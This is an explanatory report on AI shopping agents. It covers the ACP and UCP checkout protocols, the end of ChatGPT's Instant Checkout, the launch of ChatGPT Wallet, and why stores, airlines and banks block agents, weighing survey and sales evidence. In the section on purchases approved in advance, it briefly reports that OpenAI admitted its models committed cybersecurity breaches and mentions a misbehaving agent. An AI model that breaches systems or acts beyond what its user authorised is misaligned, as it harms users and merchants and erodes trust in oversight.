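| First version | September 2025 | January 2026 |
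| Latest known version | April 17, 2026 | August 25, 2026 |
| Cart added | April 2026 | March 2026 |
| How agents get product data | Mainly from feeds that merchants send | By searching the merchant's catalog, among other ways |
| Merchant of record | The merchant | The merchant |
| Who steers it | OpenAI and Stripe, plus Meta according to Stripe | A council of ten companies |
| Main consumer products | ChatGPT, Copilot and Facebook | Google Search, AI Mode and Gemini |

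UCP was broader than ACP when OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout. On March 19, Google added a shopping cart, access to retailers' catalogs and a way to link a shopper's store account. Retail TouchPoints' *Google Adds New Agentic Shopping Features as OpenAI Pivots* (2026) explained that agents could use these to build orders with several products, get current product details and apply loyalty benefits. ACP gained cart and authentication features four weeks later, but UCP has since moved further ahead. Google extended it to hotels and food delivery in May, and its optional features include loyalty programs and payments split between several methods.

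A UCP store publishes a profile listing the features it supports, and the agent's requests link to a similar profile for the agent. The store then works out which features both support. If an agent can handle discounts and loyalty points but a florist supports only discounts, the order goes ahead without points. In a Google demonstration, an agent orders a $35 bouquet, applies the code "10OFF" and gets a new total of $31.50.

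The profiles haven't spread widely either. According to Rijo's guide, just 26 sites had adopted UCP as of early September. That figure may not measure the same thing as Lumar's search for ACP files, but it makes UCP's lead look modest.

Like ACP, UCP relies on payment tokens. The agent gets a token from a digital wallet, and the store redeems it with its payment provider, according to *Strabo* (2026), a paper on agent protocols. UCP can offer Google Pay, Shop Pay and a card processor side by side, and ACP has had its own payment handlers since January.

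The products differ more than the protocols do. Stripe's token was the first to work with ACP, and Google's checkout initially accepted only Google Pay. A store might find either product too limiting, even though the underlying protocol allows more.

**Merchant control.** Under both ACP and UCP, the merchant sets the final total, can refuse an order and remains responsible for the sale. UCP also lets a store show its own checkout screen inside the AI service. PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026) explains that this helps with complicated purchases, such as customized products or tiered subscriptions. To show its own screen in ChatGPT, a retailer has to build an app, which takes more work than responding to checkout API calls.

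Gap also gave control as its reason for preferring UCP. That was reasonable in March, since Google had added the cart and account linking only days before and ACP still lacked both. But Gap was announcing its partnership with Google at the time, so it had an interest in praising Google. Its Gemini shopping features were also still in testing, so it had no sales from them to support its preference.

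Merchants also need to know that a request comes from the AI service it names. In May, the xpay guide criticized ACP for not requiring digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a request. OpenAI's version includes a signature, and OpenAI also gives merchants a list of its internet addresses. A store that accepts orders from several agents may have to check each one differently.

**Backers.** On April 24, a week after ACP's latest release, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that steers UCP. The council's founding members were Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. The announcement claimed that the industry was converging on UCP as the single open standard. PPC Land doubted this because ACP was still active, and several of the companies were using or supporting both protocols.

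Amazon's arrival on the council was a surprise because it had blocked AI bots from OpenAI, Google and others in August 2025. A council seat gives a company influence over the rules but doesn't commit it to opening its own store to outside agents.

UCP has more backers, but the AI services behind each protocol matter more to a store. Forrester considers ACP and UCP the frontrunners because ChatGPT and Gemini are popular. In early 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and the Gemini app had 750 million monthly users. Even a perfect UCP checkout does little to help a store reach ChatGPT's users if OpenAI doesn't use the protocol.

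### Whether merchants have to choose

Merchants can support both protocols, and many large ones do. Target and Wayfair send product data to ChatGPT through ACP and help steer UCP. Stripe, which helped write ACP, is on UCP's council. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that there will probably be no single winner and that waiting for one may be merchants' biggest mistake.

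How much work a store has to do depends mostly on its software. A small shop on Shopify can appear in ChatGPT and, if eligible, in Google's services without building anything for either protocol. A larger retailer can connect once through a company such as Stripe, whose Agentic Commerce Suite supports both. Gharib, who is in charge of the suite, writes in *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* that connecting to each new AI agent can otherwise take up to six months. Many retailers may need less time.

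A retailer that builds its own connections can reuse much of the work. Both protocols need accurate stock, current prices and a system that can calculate shipping and tax on request, and both have the agent create, update and complete a checkout session. But the messages aren't interchangeable. The address where an agent sends an order uses `checkout_sessions` in ACP and `checkout-sessions` in UCP, and an order ready for payment has a different status name in each.

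Sadanani reported that businesses were worried about "zombie integrations," connections built for one AI agent that become obsolete when the agent's owner changes strategy. Merchants who had built directly for Instant Checkout had just seen this happen. Using Stripe or another intermediary shifts much of that risk to a company with more engineers, though the merchant then depends on the intermediary to keep up with both protocols.

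Supporting a protocol doesn't guarantee merchants a place in the AI service, either. OpenAI decides which merchants can use checkout in ChatGPT, and Google selects merchants for its UCP features. *Google Merchant Center UCP Integration Hub* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Google had begun letting US merchants join through their existing Merchant Center accounts. Selected merchants can choose between features such as transferring a cart to their own site and taking payment on Google, according to *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026). Merchants in Canada and Australia must wait until 2027 to use the hub, even though Google announced in May that it was extending UCP to both countries.

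## ChatGPT Wallet: purchases by AI agents from November 2026

On November 13, 2026, about eight months after withdrawing Instant Checkout, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents pay on merchants' own websites. Merchants don't need to support the Agentic Commerce Protocol, because the agent fills in the same payment page that customers use. Chaya Nayak, who leads product for monetization and payments at OpenAI, called the wallet "the next step" after helping people find products, Inquisitr reported.

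### The PayPal and Visa agreements

OpenAI had already made agreements with two payment companies. In October 2025, a month after Instant Checkout launched, PayPal agreed to adopt the Agentic Commerce Protocol so that people could pay with PayPal in ChatGPT. FStech's *PayPal to bring its wallet and merchant network to ChatGPT in 2026* reported that merchants that used PayPal would also have their products listed there without building their own connections. Capital Brief's *OpenAI, PayPal partner to launch first payments wallet on ChatGPT* reported that shoppers could pay from a bank account, a PayPal balance or a card, and would keep PayPal's buyer protection.

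The companies planned to start in 2026. But the PayPal option was meant for Instant Checkout, which OpenAI withdrew that March, and PayPal is not among the three partners OpenAI named for ChatGPT Wallet. The agreement may still be in effect, since ChatGPT could list the merchants' products without a checkout in the chat.

The Visa agreement was closer to what OpenAI eventually launched. On June 10, 2026, Visa (2026) announced that it would bring its payment network and security systems to OpenAI's products. OpenAI's agents would browse, compare options and buy, while Visa would authorize the payment and watch for fraud, according to Quartz (2026). Visa's earlier attempts at agent payments had covered only one retailer or a small group of enrolled merchants, Fortune (2026) reported. Under the new plan, agents would buy from merchants that accept Visa.

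The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* argued that the deal handed Visa trust, fraud and disputes, which OpenAI had struggled with. That slightly overstates the change, because Stripe already supplied fraud scores for Instant Checkout and merchants already dealt with disputes. The bigger gain was reach, because OpenAI no longer had to sign up each store.

In June, Visa and OpenAI were still working on the feature, according to eWeek's *Visa, OpenAI Partnership Could Let ChatGPT Agents Shop for Users* (2026). By November, American Express and Mastercard had also joined.

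### Buying a lamp and a bulb

Suppose a ChatGPT Pro subscriber has added a credit card to the wallet and asks a dot to order a $6 bulb and the $40 desk lamp mentioned in the background section. Dots are OpenAI's always-on agents, each with its own computer and browser in the cloud, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's announcement and help page.

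The dot opens the shop's website, puts both products in the cart and enters the address. The shop's checkout adds $5 for shipping and $3.68 in tax, for a total of $54.68.

Some retailers also let a dot shop through their ChatGPT app, or plugin. The app gives the dot ready-made actions, such as changing a cart, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI vyřešilo platby agentů. O nákupu teď rozhoduje váš bot firewall* (2026), a Czech article that draws on The Decoder. The dot then doesn't have to find the right buttons on a web page.

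Before the dot can pay, the subscriber reviews the two products, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The subscriber should catch any mistake during this review, such as a brass lamp instead of the black one, because the check doesn't verify the dot's choices. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, Constantin reported.

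The card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The dot enters these in the shop's ordinary card fields, and the shop charges $54.68. Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card number, and the subscriber still earns the card's usual rewards.

The shop needs no new payment system because the wallet's token looks like a card number and so works in any form that accepts cards. Instant Checkout, by contrast, required the merchant's systems to handle Stripe's Shared Payment Token.

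OpenAI calls ChatGPT Wallet the first wallet to hide card details from agents and require a security check for every purchase while keeping the card's rewards and dispute protections. The claim depends on that combination, since Anthropic's Claude Duet, Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok Bot could already pay for things, in some cases with single-use cards from Stripe's Link, AI Founders reported.

### Who can use it

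The wallet is open only to US adults with a Pro subscription, and OpenAI is starting with a limited number of them, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026).

Users also need a US-issued credit card from American Express, Chase, Mastercard or Visa. Debit cards and virtual cards don't qualify, according to PyTorchKR. That excludes people who avoid credit cards and those who create a virtual card for each online store as a precaution.

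For now, people can use the wallet only when talking to a dot. OpenAI's summary of its announcement also mentions agents in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding assistant, so OpenAI probably plans to extend the wallet to them.

### Compared with Instant Checkout

| | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Where the order is placed | In the chat | In the merchant's own checkout |
| What the merchant must build | A product feed, a checkout connection and support for payment tokens, unless a platform did it | No special connection, but its security and fraud systems must accept agents |
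| Several items in one order | No | Yes, if the merchant's cart allows it |
| Refunds and disputes | The merchant gave refunds and bore chargebacks | The merchant gives refunds, and the card issuer handles disputes |
| What OpenAI earns | 4% of Shopify merchants' sales | No share of purchases for now |

Using the merchant's checkout solves several of Instant Checkout's problems. The dot can buy the lamp and the bulb together because the shop's cart has always allowed it. Discount codes and store pickup should also work for the same reason, although a dot may not manage every checkout equally well. An order from two shops would presumably still need two approvals, since each purchase requires its own security check.

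The rules on disputes have changed less than the table might suggest, since people who paid through Instant Checkout could also dispute a charge with their card issuer. Merchants generally lose the money when a chargeback succeeds, so AI Founders is too optimistic on their behalf when it concludes that payment risk is no longer a good reason to refuse agents. It argues that the wallet largely settles who pays for an agent's mistake, because the customer has the same right to a chargeback as with any other online order. That right may also be less useful to buyers than it sounds, since OpenAI says the card's protections cover "eligible" disputes, such as a defective item. A subscriber who approved a brass lamp on the review screen would have a hard time arguing that the purchase was unauthorized, and would probably have to rely on the shop's return policy.

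OpenAI is not taking a cut of purchases for now, Constantin reported, citing CNBC. At the old 4% rate, it would have earned about $2.19 on the lamp and bulb. OpenAI would also find such a fee harder to collect now, because Instant Checkout merchants had agreed to its terms, whereas a lamp shop that receives an order from a dot may have no agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI could instead charge the user or negotiate a payment from the card networks, but it has not announced either.

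### Why shops turn agents away

Shops had to set up Instant Checkout before they could sell through it. With the wallet, a shop might make a sale without any setup, or its software might block the dot without the owner finding out.

Many online stores use security services to filter out automated visitors because bots copy prices, buy up scarce goods for resale and test stolen card numbers. According to *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026), a site that blocks an AI agent may have done so for security, mistaken it for a scraper (a program that copies web pages in bulk), or banned it on purpose.

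An agent that reaches the checkout can still fail there because fraud checks look for bots using cards, and a dot is such a bot. The order also comes from a cloud computer rather than the customer's home, and the card number may be new to the shop.

OpenAI acknowledges that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. A cancellation can be worse for the customer than an immediate refusal, because someone who has approved the lamp may stop looking for one and learn the next day that the shop canceled the order.

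Other parts of a store may not be ready either. Jarboe (2026) reported in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* that tests by QAwerk, a software testing company, found problems with checkouts, product data and refunds when agents work at machine speed. QAwerk sells testing, so it benefits if stores worry about these problems. But its findings fit OpenAI's decision to start with a small group and learn from real purchases.

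### How a shop can recognize a dot

OpenAI published a guide for merchants, the Commerce Partner Playbook, alongside the wallet. The playbook tells merchants to make sure their firewalls accept requests signed with Web Bot Auth, according to PyTorchKR. Web Bot Auth lets websites check which company runs a bot.

A visitor's browser normally identifies itself with a line of text that any program can copy, so a scraper could pretend to be a dot. With Web Bot Auth, OpenAI keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The dot's requests carry a signature that a scraper can't create without the secret key, and the lamp shop's firewall checks that signature with the public key.

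The signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's system, but it gives no information about the customer. If a thief added a stolen card to an account, the dot's requests would still have valid signatures. The playbook therefore also asks merchants to check that their fraud systems read the user information in the request's "Forwarded" header. Websites generally use this header to pass along the network address of the person behind an intermediary. Without it, orders from many customers could seem to come from the same group of computers.

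Card networks have their own ways to identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay ties each transaction to a specific authorized agent, so the customer can see which agent bought the goods and where. Visa runs its Trusted Agent Protocol with Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay, according to The Next Web. These systems help with the payment, but the agent first has to get past the shop's firewall.

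OpenAI is also working with the fraud-prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and with the payment providers Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe. This could matter more than the playbook, because a fraud company can adjust its system once for many stores, including small ones whose owners are unlikely to read a guide about signed requests.

The checkout tools that Shopify introduced for browser agents in September use WebMCP, as Southern (2026) reported in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*. WebMCP lets a website offer functions to agents directly, so they don't have to work out what each button does. Dots would benefit only if OpenAI's browser supports WebMCP.

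Shops can still refuse agents that have signatures. A retailer that wants to keep dots out can use the signature to recognize and block them more reliably.

### Who refuses agents, and why

Amazon is the largest store to ban AI agents, according to AI Founders. When Meta's Muse began shopping for people in September 2026, Amazon blocked it almost immediately, while Shopify allowed it. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) called this the first sign of battle lines in online spending.

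Amazon steers customers to its own assistant, Alexa, so it has a commercial reason to keep competitors out. A dot could compare Amazon's lamp with those at five other stores and buy the cheapest. A person would also be more likely than a dot to notice the other products Amazon suggests.

**United Airlines.** Two days before the wallet launched, United announced a ban on agents that book flights. The airline said these agents pose security risks and could violate federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. The policy also restricts agents that go through travel agencies and other booking sites, as Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Security matters more to an airline than to a lamp shop because a booking includes personal details that must match the traveler's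 identity documents. But the ban also keeps customers on United's website and app, where it can sell them seats and upgrades.

**Banks and card companies.** American Express helped build the wallet, but in late November it warned customers that agents using their login credentials might lose access, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). JPMorgan, whose Chase credit cards work in the wallet, blocks AI agents. Supporting the wallet is compatible with restricting agent logins, because an agent with a customer's password may be able to see and do almost anything in the account, whereas the wallet lets a dot pay for one purchase that the customer has approved. AI Founders reported that the large US banks that blocked such logins were worried mainly about who would pay for the damage.

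Walmart sets conditions for the agents it accepts. According to AI Founders, its gateway gives each agent a profile, an approval step and a spending limit. Walmart can therefore tell agents apart and set limits on them, which a store that leaves its website open to agents can't easily do.

AI Founders points out that most stores, unlike these companies, have no policy, only the default settings of their security software, which often block bots. These blocks are easier to fix than Amazon's, since the store owner may want the sale. Either kind of block stops the wallet's users from buying, and they can't easily tell beforehand which stores will work.

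### Purchases approved in advance

A subscriber must currently approve every purchase. OpenAI expects people to eventually hand over purchases completely, within limits on spending, product categories or time periods. It says it would add stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorized.

Spending limits had been part of the plan since the Visa agreement. Schisgall listed them alongside required approvals in June, in *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*. OpenAI launched the wallet with approval required for each purchase and left advance permission for later.

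This order makes sense, because advance permission removes the step where people catch mistakes. Suppose someone lets a dot spend up to $30 a month on coffee. If their usual $20 bag sells out, the dot might buy a $28 bag of decaf. The purchase fits the spending limit and the category, but the customer doesn't want it. The record would include their authorization to spend up to $30 on coffee, but that wouldn't settle whether they, the shop or OpenAI should pay for the mistake.

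Advance permission would also save people more effort. Someone who orders the same coffee every month currently has to check and approve each order, which may take about as long as tapping "reorder" in the shop's app. The current wallet is more useful for orders that take longer to prepare, such as a list of 12 art supplies for a class.

People would have to trust OpenAI more to use this feature. Steele notes that potential customers hear many stories about AI making things up, and that OpenAI has admitted its models committed cybersecurity breaches. The token limits what a misbehaving dot could do with a card but doesn't make the dot better at following instructions.

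### Early results

OpenAI launched the wallet without publishing a list of participating merchants or a sales target, and no purchase figures appear to have come out by early December. With so few eligible users, a low number would be weak evidence of low demand.

In the available figures, other agents account for very few orders. According to AI Founders, DoorDash and Uber reported agent orders in the hundreds, compared with hundreds of millions of rides and deliveries. If both counts cover the same period, agents placed fewer than one in 100,000 orders.

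Rides and takeout are a hard test for agents, though, because both companies' apps already store the customer's address and card, and a regular customer can order in a few taps. An agent could save more time on an unfamiliar website, where the customer would have to find the product, create an account and type in an address.

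## Setback or missing infrastructure: the explanations compared

OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout lacked flexibility, which does not fully explain why shoppers bought so little through it or why OpenAI withdrew the feature instead of improving it. Outside commentators have offered four explanations, each of which makes different predictions.

Many shoppers may not want to pay in a chat. James Martin takes this view in Search Engine Land's *New data*, which presents a 2026 survey by the trend-tracking company Exploding Topics. He found that people who gladly use AI to research products often refuse to let it spend their money, and he suspects OpenAI came to the same conclusion. If he is right, sales should have been poor even where ChatGPT offered plenty of goods from well-run stores, and other companies' chat checkouts should have struggled too.

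Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, who also defended the 4% fee, thinks the systems were not ready. In American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, he lists what AI shopping has to handle across thousands of merchants, including product data, fraud, tax, liability and loyalty programs. On this view, shoppers would have bought more from a checkout that worked, and sales should rise as companies fill the gaps.

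Marshal Cohen of Circana emphasizes the merchants, who he thinks have no reason to hand their customers to someone else. If he is right, stores would stay out of Instant Checkout even when they could join, but would quickly sign up for ChatGPT shopping once they could keep their own checkouts.

Richard Crone of Crone Consulting considers the retreat a business decision. He told American Banker that OpenAI wanted to earn money from clicks and from actions such as purchases or sign-ups, and to prove that this worked before the second half of the year, when most retailers stop adding new shopping technology. Forrester suggested that OpenAI might instead leave checkout partly to Amazon, its new investor. In either case, OpenAI might have dropped Instant Checkout even if sales through it had been reasonably good.

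These explanations can overlap. Reluctant shoppers, missing systems and reluctant merchants could all have contributed to low sales. A better business would give OpenAI a reason to drop a poorly selling product instead of fixing it.

### The explanations and the three trials

| Trial | What happened | What it favors | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy | Millions of items, few sales | Shoppers' reluctance | Dislike of paying in a chat from the difficulty of choosing handmade goods there |
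| Walmart | 200,000 products but no cart, and a conversion rate one-third of that for products with a link | Shoppers' reluctance or a missing cart | Distrust of the payment screen from dislike of extra boxes and fees |
| Shopify | A few dozen stores at most | Missing systems | OpenAI's slow approvals from merchants' own hesitation |

Merchants' reluctance to join could explain why shoppers had so few stores to choose from besides Etsy and Walmart, but not why those two companies' products sold badly in the chat, since both had joined.

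The trials don't show whether OpenAI had a better use for its engineers, because that depends on its other options. OpenAI also never tried Instant Checkout with a wide selection, a full cart and membership benefits together. Walmart's own app in ChatGPT later came closest to combining them, but the only conversion figure for it is unconfirmed.

### What shoppers tell survey companies

Only a minority of Americans looked for products in ChatGPT while Instant Checkout was running. In December 2025, Forrester found that 35% of Gen Z adults who use the internet had done so in the previous month, along with 32% of Millennials and 23% of Gen X. Among older people, the share was in the single digits.

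US adoption of Instant Checkout stayed "low and stagnant" from its debut to its end, according to Forrester. In March 2026, the firm asked regular users of AI answer services in the United States, Britain and Canada how they used those services. Completing a purchase was the least common use they reported. But Instant Checkout was open only to US users, so the British and Canadian respondents had less opportunity to buy in a chat.

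Two other surveys seem to contradict each other. Exploding Topics surveyed 1,009 US consumers, of whom 78% had used AI for shopping in the previous six months. Only 2.18% of those AI shoppers, about 17 people, said they went through the whole process in AI, from research to checkout. But *How AI Tools Influence the Modern Buyer Journey* (Loktionova, 2026) reported that 22% of 1,030 US shoppers who had tried AI had completed a purchase inside an AI tool. Loktionova's December 2025 survey was for Semrush, which also owns Exploding Topics.

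Part of the gap comes from differences in the survey questions. Exploding Topics asked people to choose the description that best fit how they shop, while Semrush counted anyone who had ever bought something this way. A person who bought one mug in ChatGPT and everything else on Amazon would appear only in Semrush's figure.

Even so, 22% looks too high. If just 50 million Americans had tried an AI tool, 22% would be 11 million buyers, which is hard to reconcile with the low volume Etsy described. Some respondents may have counted following a chatbot's link to a store, or buying with help from a store's own assistant.

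Answers to Exploding Topics' questions about trust more directly support the idea that shoppers were unwilling. About 51% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI tools storing their card details. When the company described checkouts like ChatGPT's, 41% said they were skeptical and 33% suspicious, but people could choose several answers, and 32% said they were excited. Among those who used AI to shop at least weekly, 73% said such tools made them more likely to shop with AI more often.

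The survey also suggests a simpler reason for low sales, which is that many people may not have known about the "Buy" button, rather than having rejected it. About 43% of respondents had never heard of checkouts inside AI tools, and another 23% were only vaguely aware of them.

Some widely quoted surveys are weaker evidence than they look. In January, Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers whether they would let AI make purchase decisions, and at most 11% agreed for any type of product, even household supplies. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. With Instant Checkout, however, shoppers still chose the product and pressed "Buy," so people who would never let AI choose for them might still be willing to pay in ChatGPT.

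### How often people ask ChatGPT about products

OpenAI has released two different figures for how much of ChatGPT's use concerns shopping. A 2025 study using OpenAI's data found that 2.1% of conversations involved products people could buy. In June 2026, OpenAI said in a webinar that one in five conversations showed an intention to shop, according to eCommerce Fastlane.

Most of this apparent tenfold rise probably comes from a broader definition. Profound used the same method throughout its sample of 7.5 million conversations, and the commercial share rose from 13.9% in June 2025 to 19.2% a year later. Its "commercial" category includes mortgages, flights and industrial contracts, which users could not buy with Instant Checkout.

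In Profound's sample, the share stayed at around 14% to 15% through late 2025, apart from jumps around Black Friday and Christmas, and began its steady climb in April 2026. Instant Checkout therefore didn't noticeably increase how often people discussed purchases, and the growth came after OpenAI removed it. The relaunched shopping features, new models, or a growing habit of asking ChatGPT about everything may have contributed.

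ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If 2.1% of messages concerned products, that was about 53 million a day. If a fifth of these came from the United States and one in a thousand of those led to an order, Instant Checkout would have had more than 10,000 orders a day. A lack of product questions is therefore a poor explanation for its failure.

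### Whether visitors from AI services buy

If people use ChatGPT only for research, those who click through to a store should rarely buy. This was roughly true before Instant Checkout. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) covers the 973 online stores mentioned earlier. In the six months to early August 2025, ChatGPT sent these stores 4.1 million visits, and about 1.1% of them led to an order (44,437 orders). The rate for all visits to the stores was about 1.5%.

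Some of that difference depends on which stores the visitors went to. After adjusting for the store, device and month, Kaiser and Schulze estimated that visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, and visitors from affiliate links were 86% more likely. Only visitors from paid social media ads were less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT. But on sites selling complex products or services, ChatGPT's visitors were more likely to buy than those from unpaid search or email.

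The software company Adobe has followed visitors from all AI services since then. Its figures compare how often their visits end in a purchase with the rate for other visits to US retail sites:

| Period | Conversion rate of visits from AI services |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 9% lower |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% higher |
| March 2026 | 42% higher |
| July 2026 | 60% higher |
| September 2026 | 90% higher |
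| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher |

*AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) contains the August and September figures, and Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) contains both Cyber Monday figures. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) covered the March result. The lower figure for Cyber Monday 2026 may only reflect big discounts, which made other shoppers more likely to buy that day.

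Digital Commerce 360 reported that by July 2026, shoppers who came to online stores from AI services had been more likely to buy than other visitors for 11 months in a row. That run began in September 2025, when Instant Checkout launched, and covers the whole time it was available. Few people were paying inside ChatGPT during that time, but the higher purchase rate in stores counts against the idea that AI users only browse and is compatible with the idea that they prefer to pay elsewhere.

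But people who click are a select group. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records of Americans' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions included a click to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many people use ChatGPT for tasks like editing an email, which give them no reason to click.

Stores can therefore have a high conversion rate among visitors from ChatGPT but few sales per conversation. Suppose 2% of visitors from Google buy something and 3.4% of those from ChatGPT do. A thousand Google searches bring a store 311 visits and about six orders, while a thousand ChatGPT sessions bring 54 visits and about two orders. For the same reason, Instant Checkout's conversion rate among people shown a product would look low beside Adobe's figures.

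Stores also fail to identify many of the shoppers ChatGPT sends them. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked the AI conversations of volunteers in two English-speaking countries to their later visits to 20 large retailers. After an AI service recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of the visits to that store within a day showed no sign of having come through the AI's link. More than half followed a web search.

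The AI's answer still seems to have guided these visits. On days when people opened a product page at a store where the AI had named a specific product, 44% viewed a product from their own answer. When Iannelli and Ai compared the pages with a similar answer given to someone else, the figure was 1.5%. They measured visits, not purchases. They also work at the company Scrunch AI, which did not disclose the size of its panel. But they found almost the same pattern in a separate five-month period.

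Some people who seemed only to research products in ChatGPT may have been ready to buy. Someone might ask about running watches, search Google for the recommended model ten minutes later and buy it from a store. The data can't show whether such shoppers avoided ChatGPT's checkout or never saw a "Buy" button for the product they wanted.

Talking to a chatbot doesn't in itself seem to discourage buyers. In a field experiment on an online shopping platform, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) compared customers who could ask an AI chatbot questions before buying with customers who couldn't. The share who placed an order was 21.7% higher with the chatbot, and sales were 16.3% higher. However, those customers were already on a shopping platform, while many ChatGPT users come for something else.

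### Paying in other chatbots

The biggest counterexample to the idea that people won't pay in a chat is Qwen, Alibaba's AI app in China. In January 2026, Alibaba connected Qwen to its shopping site Taobao, its travel service and the payment service Alipay (Alibaba, 2026). Users could ask for a drink, change the order and pay without leaving the conversation. From February 6 to 11, they placed more than 120 million orders, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen App’s CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders*.

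City AM's *Alipay AI Payment Exceeds 120 Million Transactions in One Week* gives Alipay's own count. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because Forrester reports that most of Alipay's transactions came from Qwen. They still amount to about 20 million orders a day, in an app with fewer users than its main Chinese competitors.

Alibaba paid for much of this demand. It offered free drinks and other coupons to people who completed a purchase in Qwen, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba’s latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce*. Users ordered ten million milk teas and other drinks on the first day, which briefly overwhelmed the app, and Alibaba paused parts of the promotion. People will evidently use a payment screen in a chat to get a free drink, but they may not use it at full price. The best evidence would be how many kept ordering after their coupons ran out.

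The goods also suited shopping by chat. Most of the orders were for food and drink, which people buy often and without much research. Someone ordering a milk tea wants it right away, so they don't mind that it arrives separately from next week's groceries. The lack of a cart, which frustrated Walmart's customers, would matter much less.

Alibaba also avoided most of the problems on Jones's list because it controls the shopping services and has close ties to Alipay. It didn't have to persuade Taobao to share its customers or ask millions of people to enter a card number. EMARKETER's *Alibaba extends end-to-end agentic commerce capabilities to Taobao, Tmall* describes this combination of shopping and payments as a major advantage.

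Amazon has a similar advantage because it owns both the store and its shopping assistant, Rufus. Forrester reported that Amazon, in late 2025, estimated Rufus had added $10 billion to its annualized sales. That suggests people will buy with a chatbot's help in a store they already use. But Amazon made the estimate itself, and people who ask Rufus about a vacuum cleaner may already have decided to buy one.

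People have paid in Qwen's chat, so the strongest version of the claim about shoppers, that they won't pay in a chat at all, is false. But Alibaba had the coupons, the suitable products and the shared ownership at the same time, so Qwen's example doesn't show which of these would have saved Instant Checkout.

There is less evidence from the American rivals. Axios called Gap's plan to sell inside Google's Gemini an early test of whether shoppers would change their habits, but the feature was still in testing when Gap announced it in March. Gap's choice shows that some large retailers will accept a checkout in someone else's chatbot. Forrester's timeline lists the January launch of Microsoft's Copilot Checkout but gives no sales results. Microsoft has kept it running, which could mean that it sells well or that it costs little to maintain.

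More recently, AI agents that place orders for people made 197 times as many orders over the Thanksgiving period as in the 2025 peak season, according to *Agentic BFCM* (2026) by Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. Meta's Muse placed 53% of them, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). Meta had opened Muse to shopping only that September, so a new service can find users quickly.

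More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders that day (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*).

People who use agents seem willing to spend. Forter found that their average order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. But these early users are probably unusual, and a few expensive orders can raise the average. In the Exploding Topics survey, fewer than one in eight people would let AI spend more than $100 on its own.

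### Missing systems or an unfinished product

Shopify's experience is the best evidence that infrastructure was missing, and some evidence from outside OpenAI supports this explanation too. Aaron McPherson of AFM Consulting tested several chatbots around the time of the retreat and told American Banker that only Gemini could really handle purchases. He credited Google Shopping, which was already connected to merchants' catalogs and prices. Even on Gemini, he found few merchants and a limited selection.

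OpenAI had no such base. According to Morton, The Information reported that it was also unprepared to keep stock data current and detect fraud.

Walmart is the best counterexample to the missing-infrastructure explanation. It already had tax calculation, stock records and fraud checks for its 200,000 products, yet shoppers were still less likely to buy in the chat. The main things they lacked there were a cart, membership benefits and a single delivery for several items.

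"Missing infrastructure" covers two different problems. Getting millions of merchants to describe their products in the same way is an industry-wide problem that may take many years to solve. Adding a cart to ChatGPT was OpenAI's job, and the company had promised one at the launch. If the cart was the main obstacle, Instant Checkout failed partly because OpenAI launched it unfinished and withdrew it before completing it.

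Leigh McKenzie of Semrush called standardizing product data a "decade-scale problem," but she also blamed a lack of trust. She told Search Engine Land that people still turn to familiar ways to pay, such as Apple Pay and Amazon's one-click ordering. Her two reasons would be hard to tell apart in sales figures, because bad product data can also reduce trust, for example when a shopper sees a wrong price in ChatGPT.

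### How much merchants' reluctance explains

After the relaunch, merchants behaved roughly as Cohen's account predicts. The Keyword reported that Target, Best Buy and five other large retailers were supplying product data to ChatGPT on the day OpenAI let stores keep their own checkouts. Merchants had reason to worry about control on other services too. Morton reported that when Amazon tested a service that buys from other companies' websites, small businesses complained that it had listed their products without permission.

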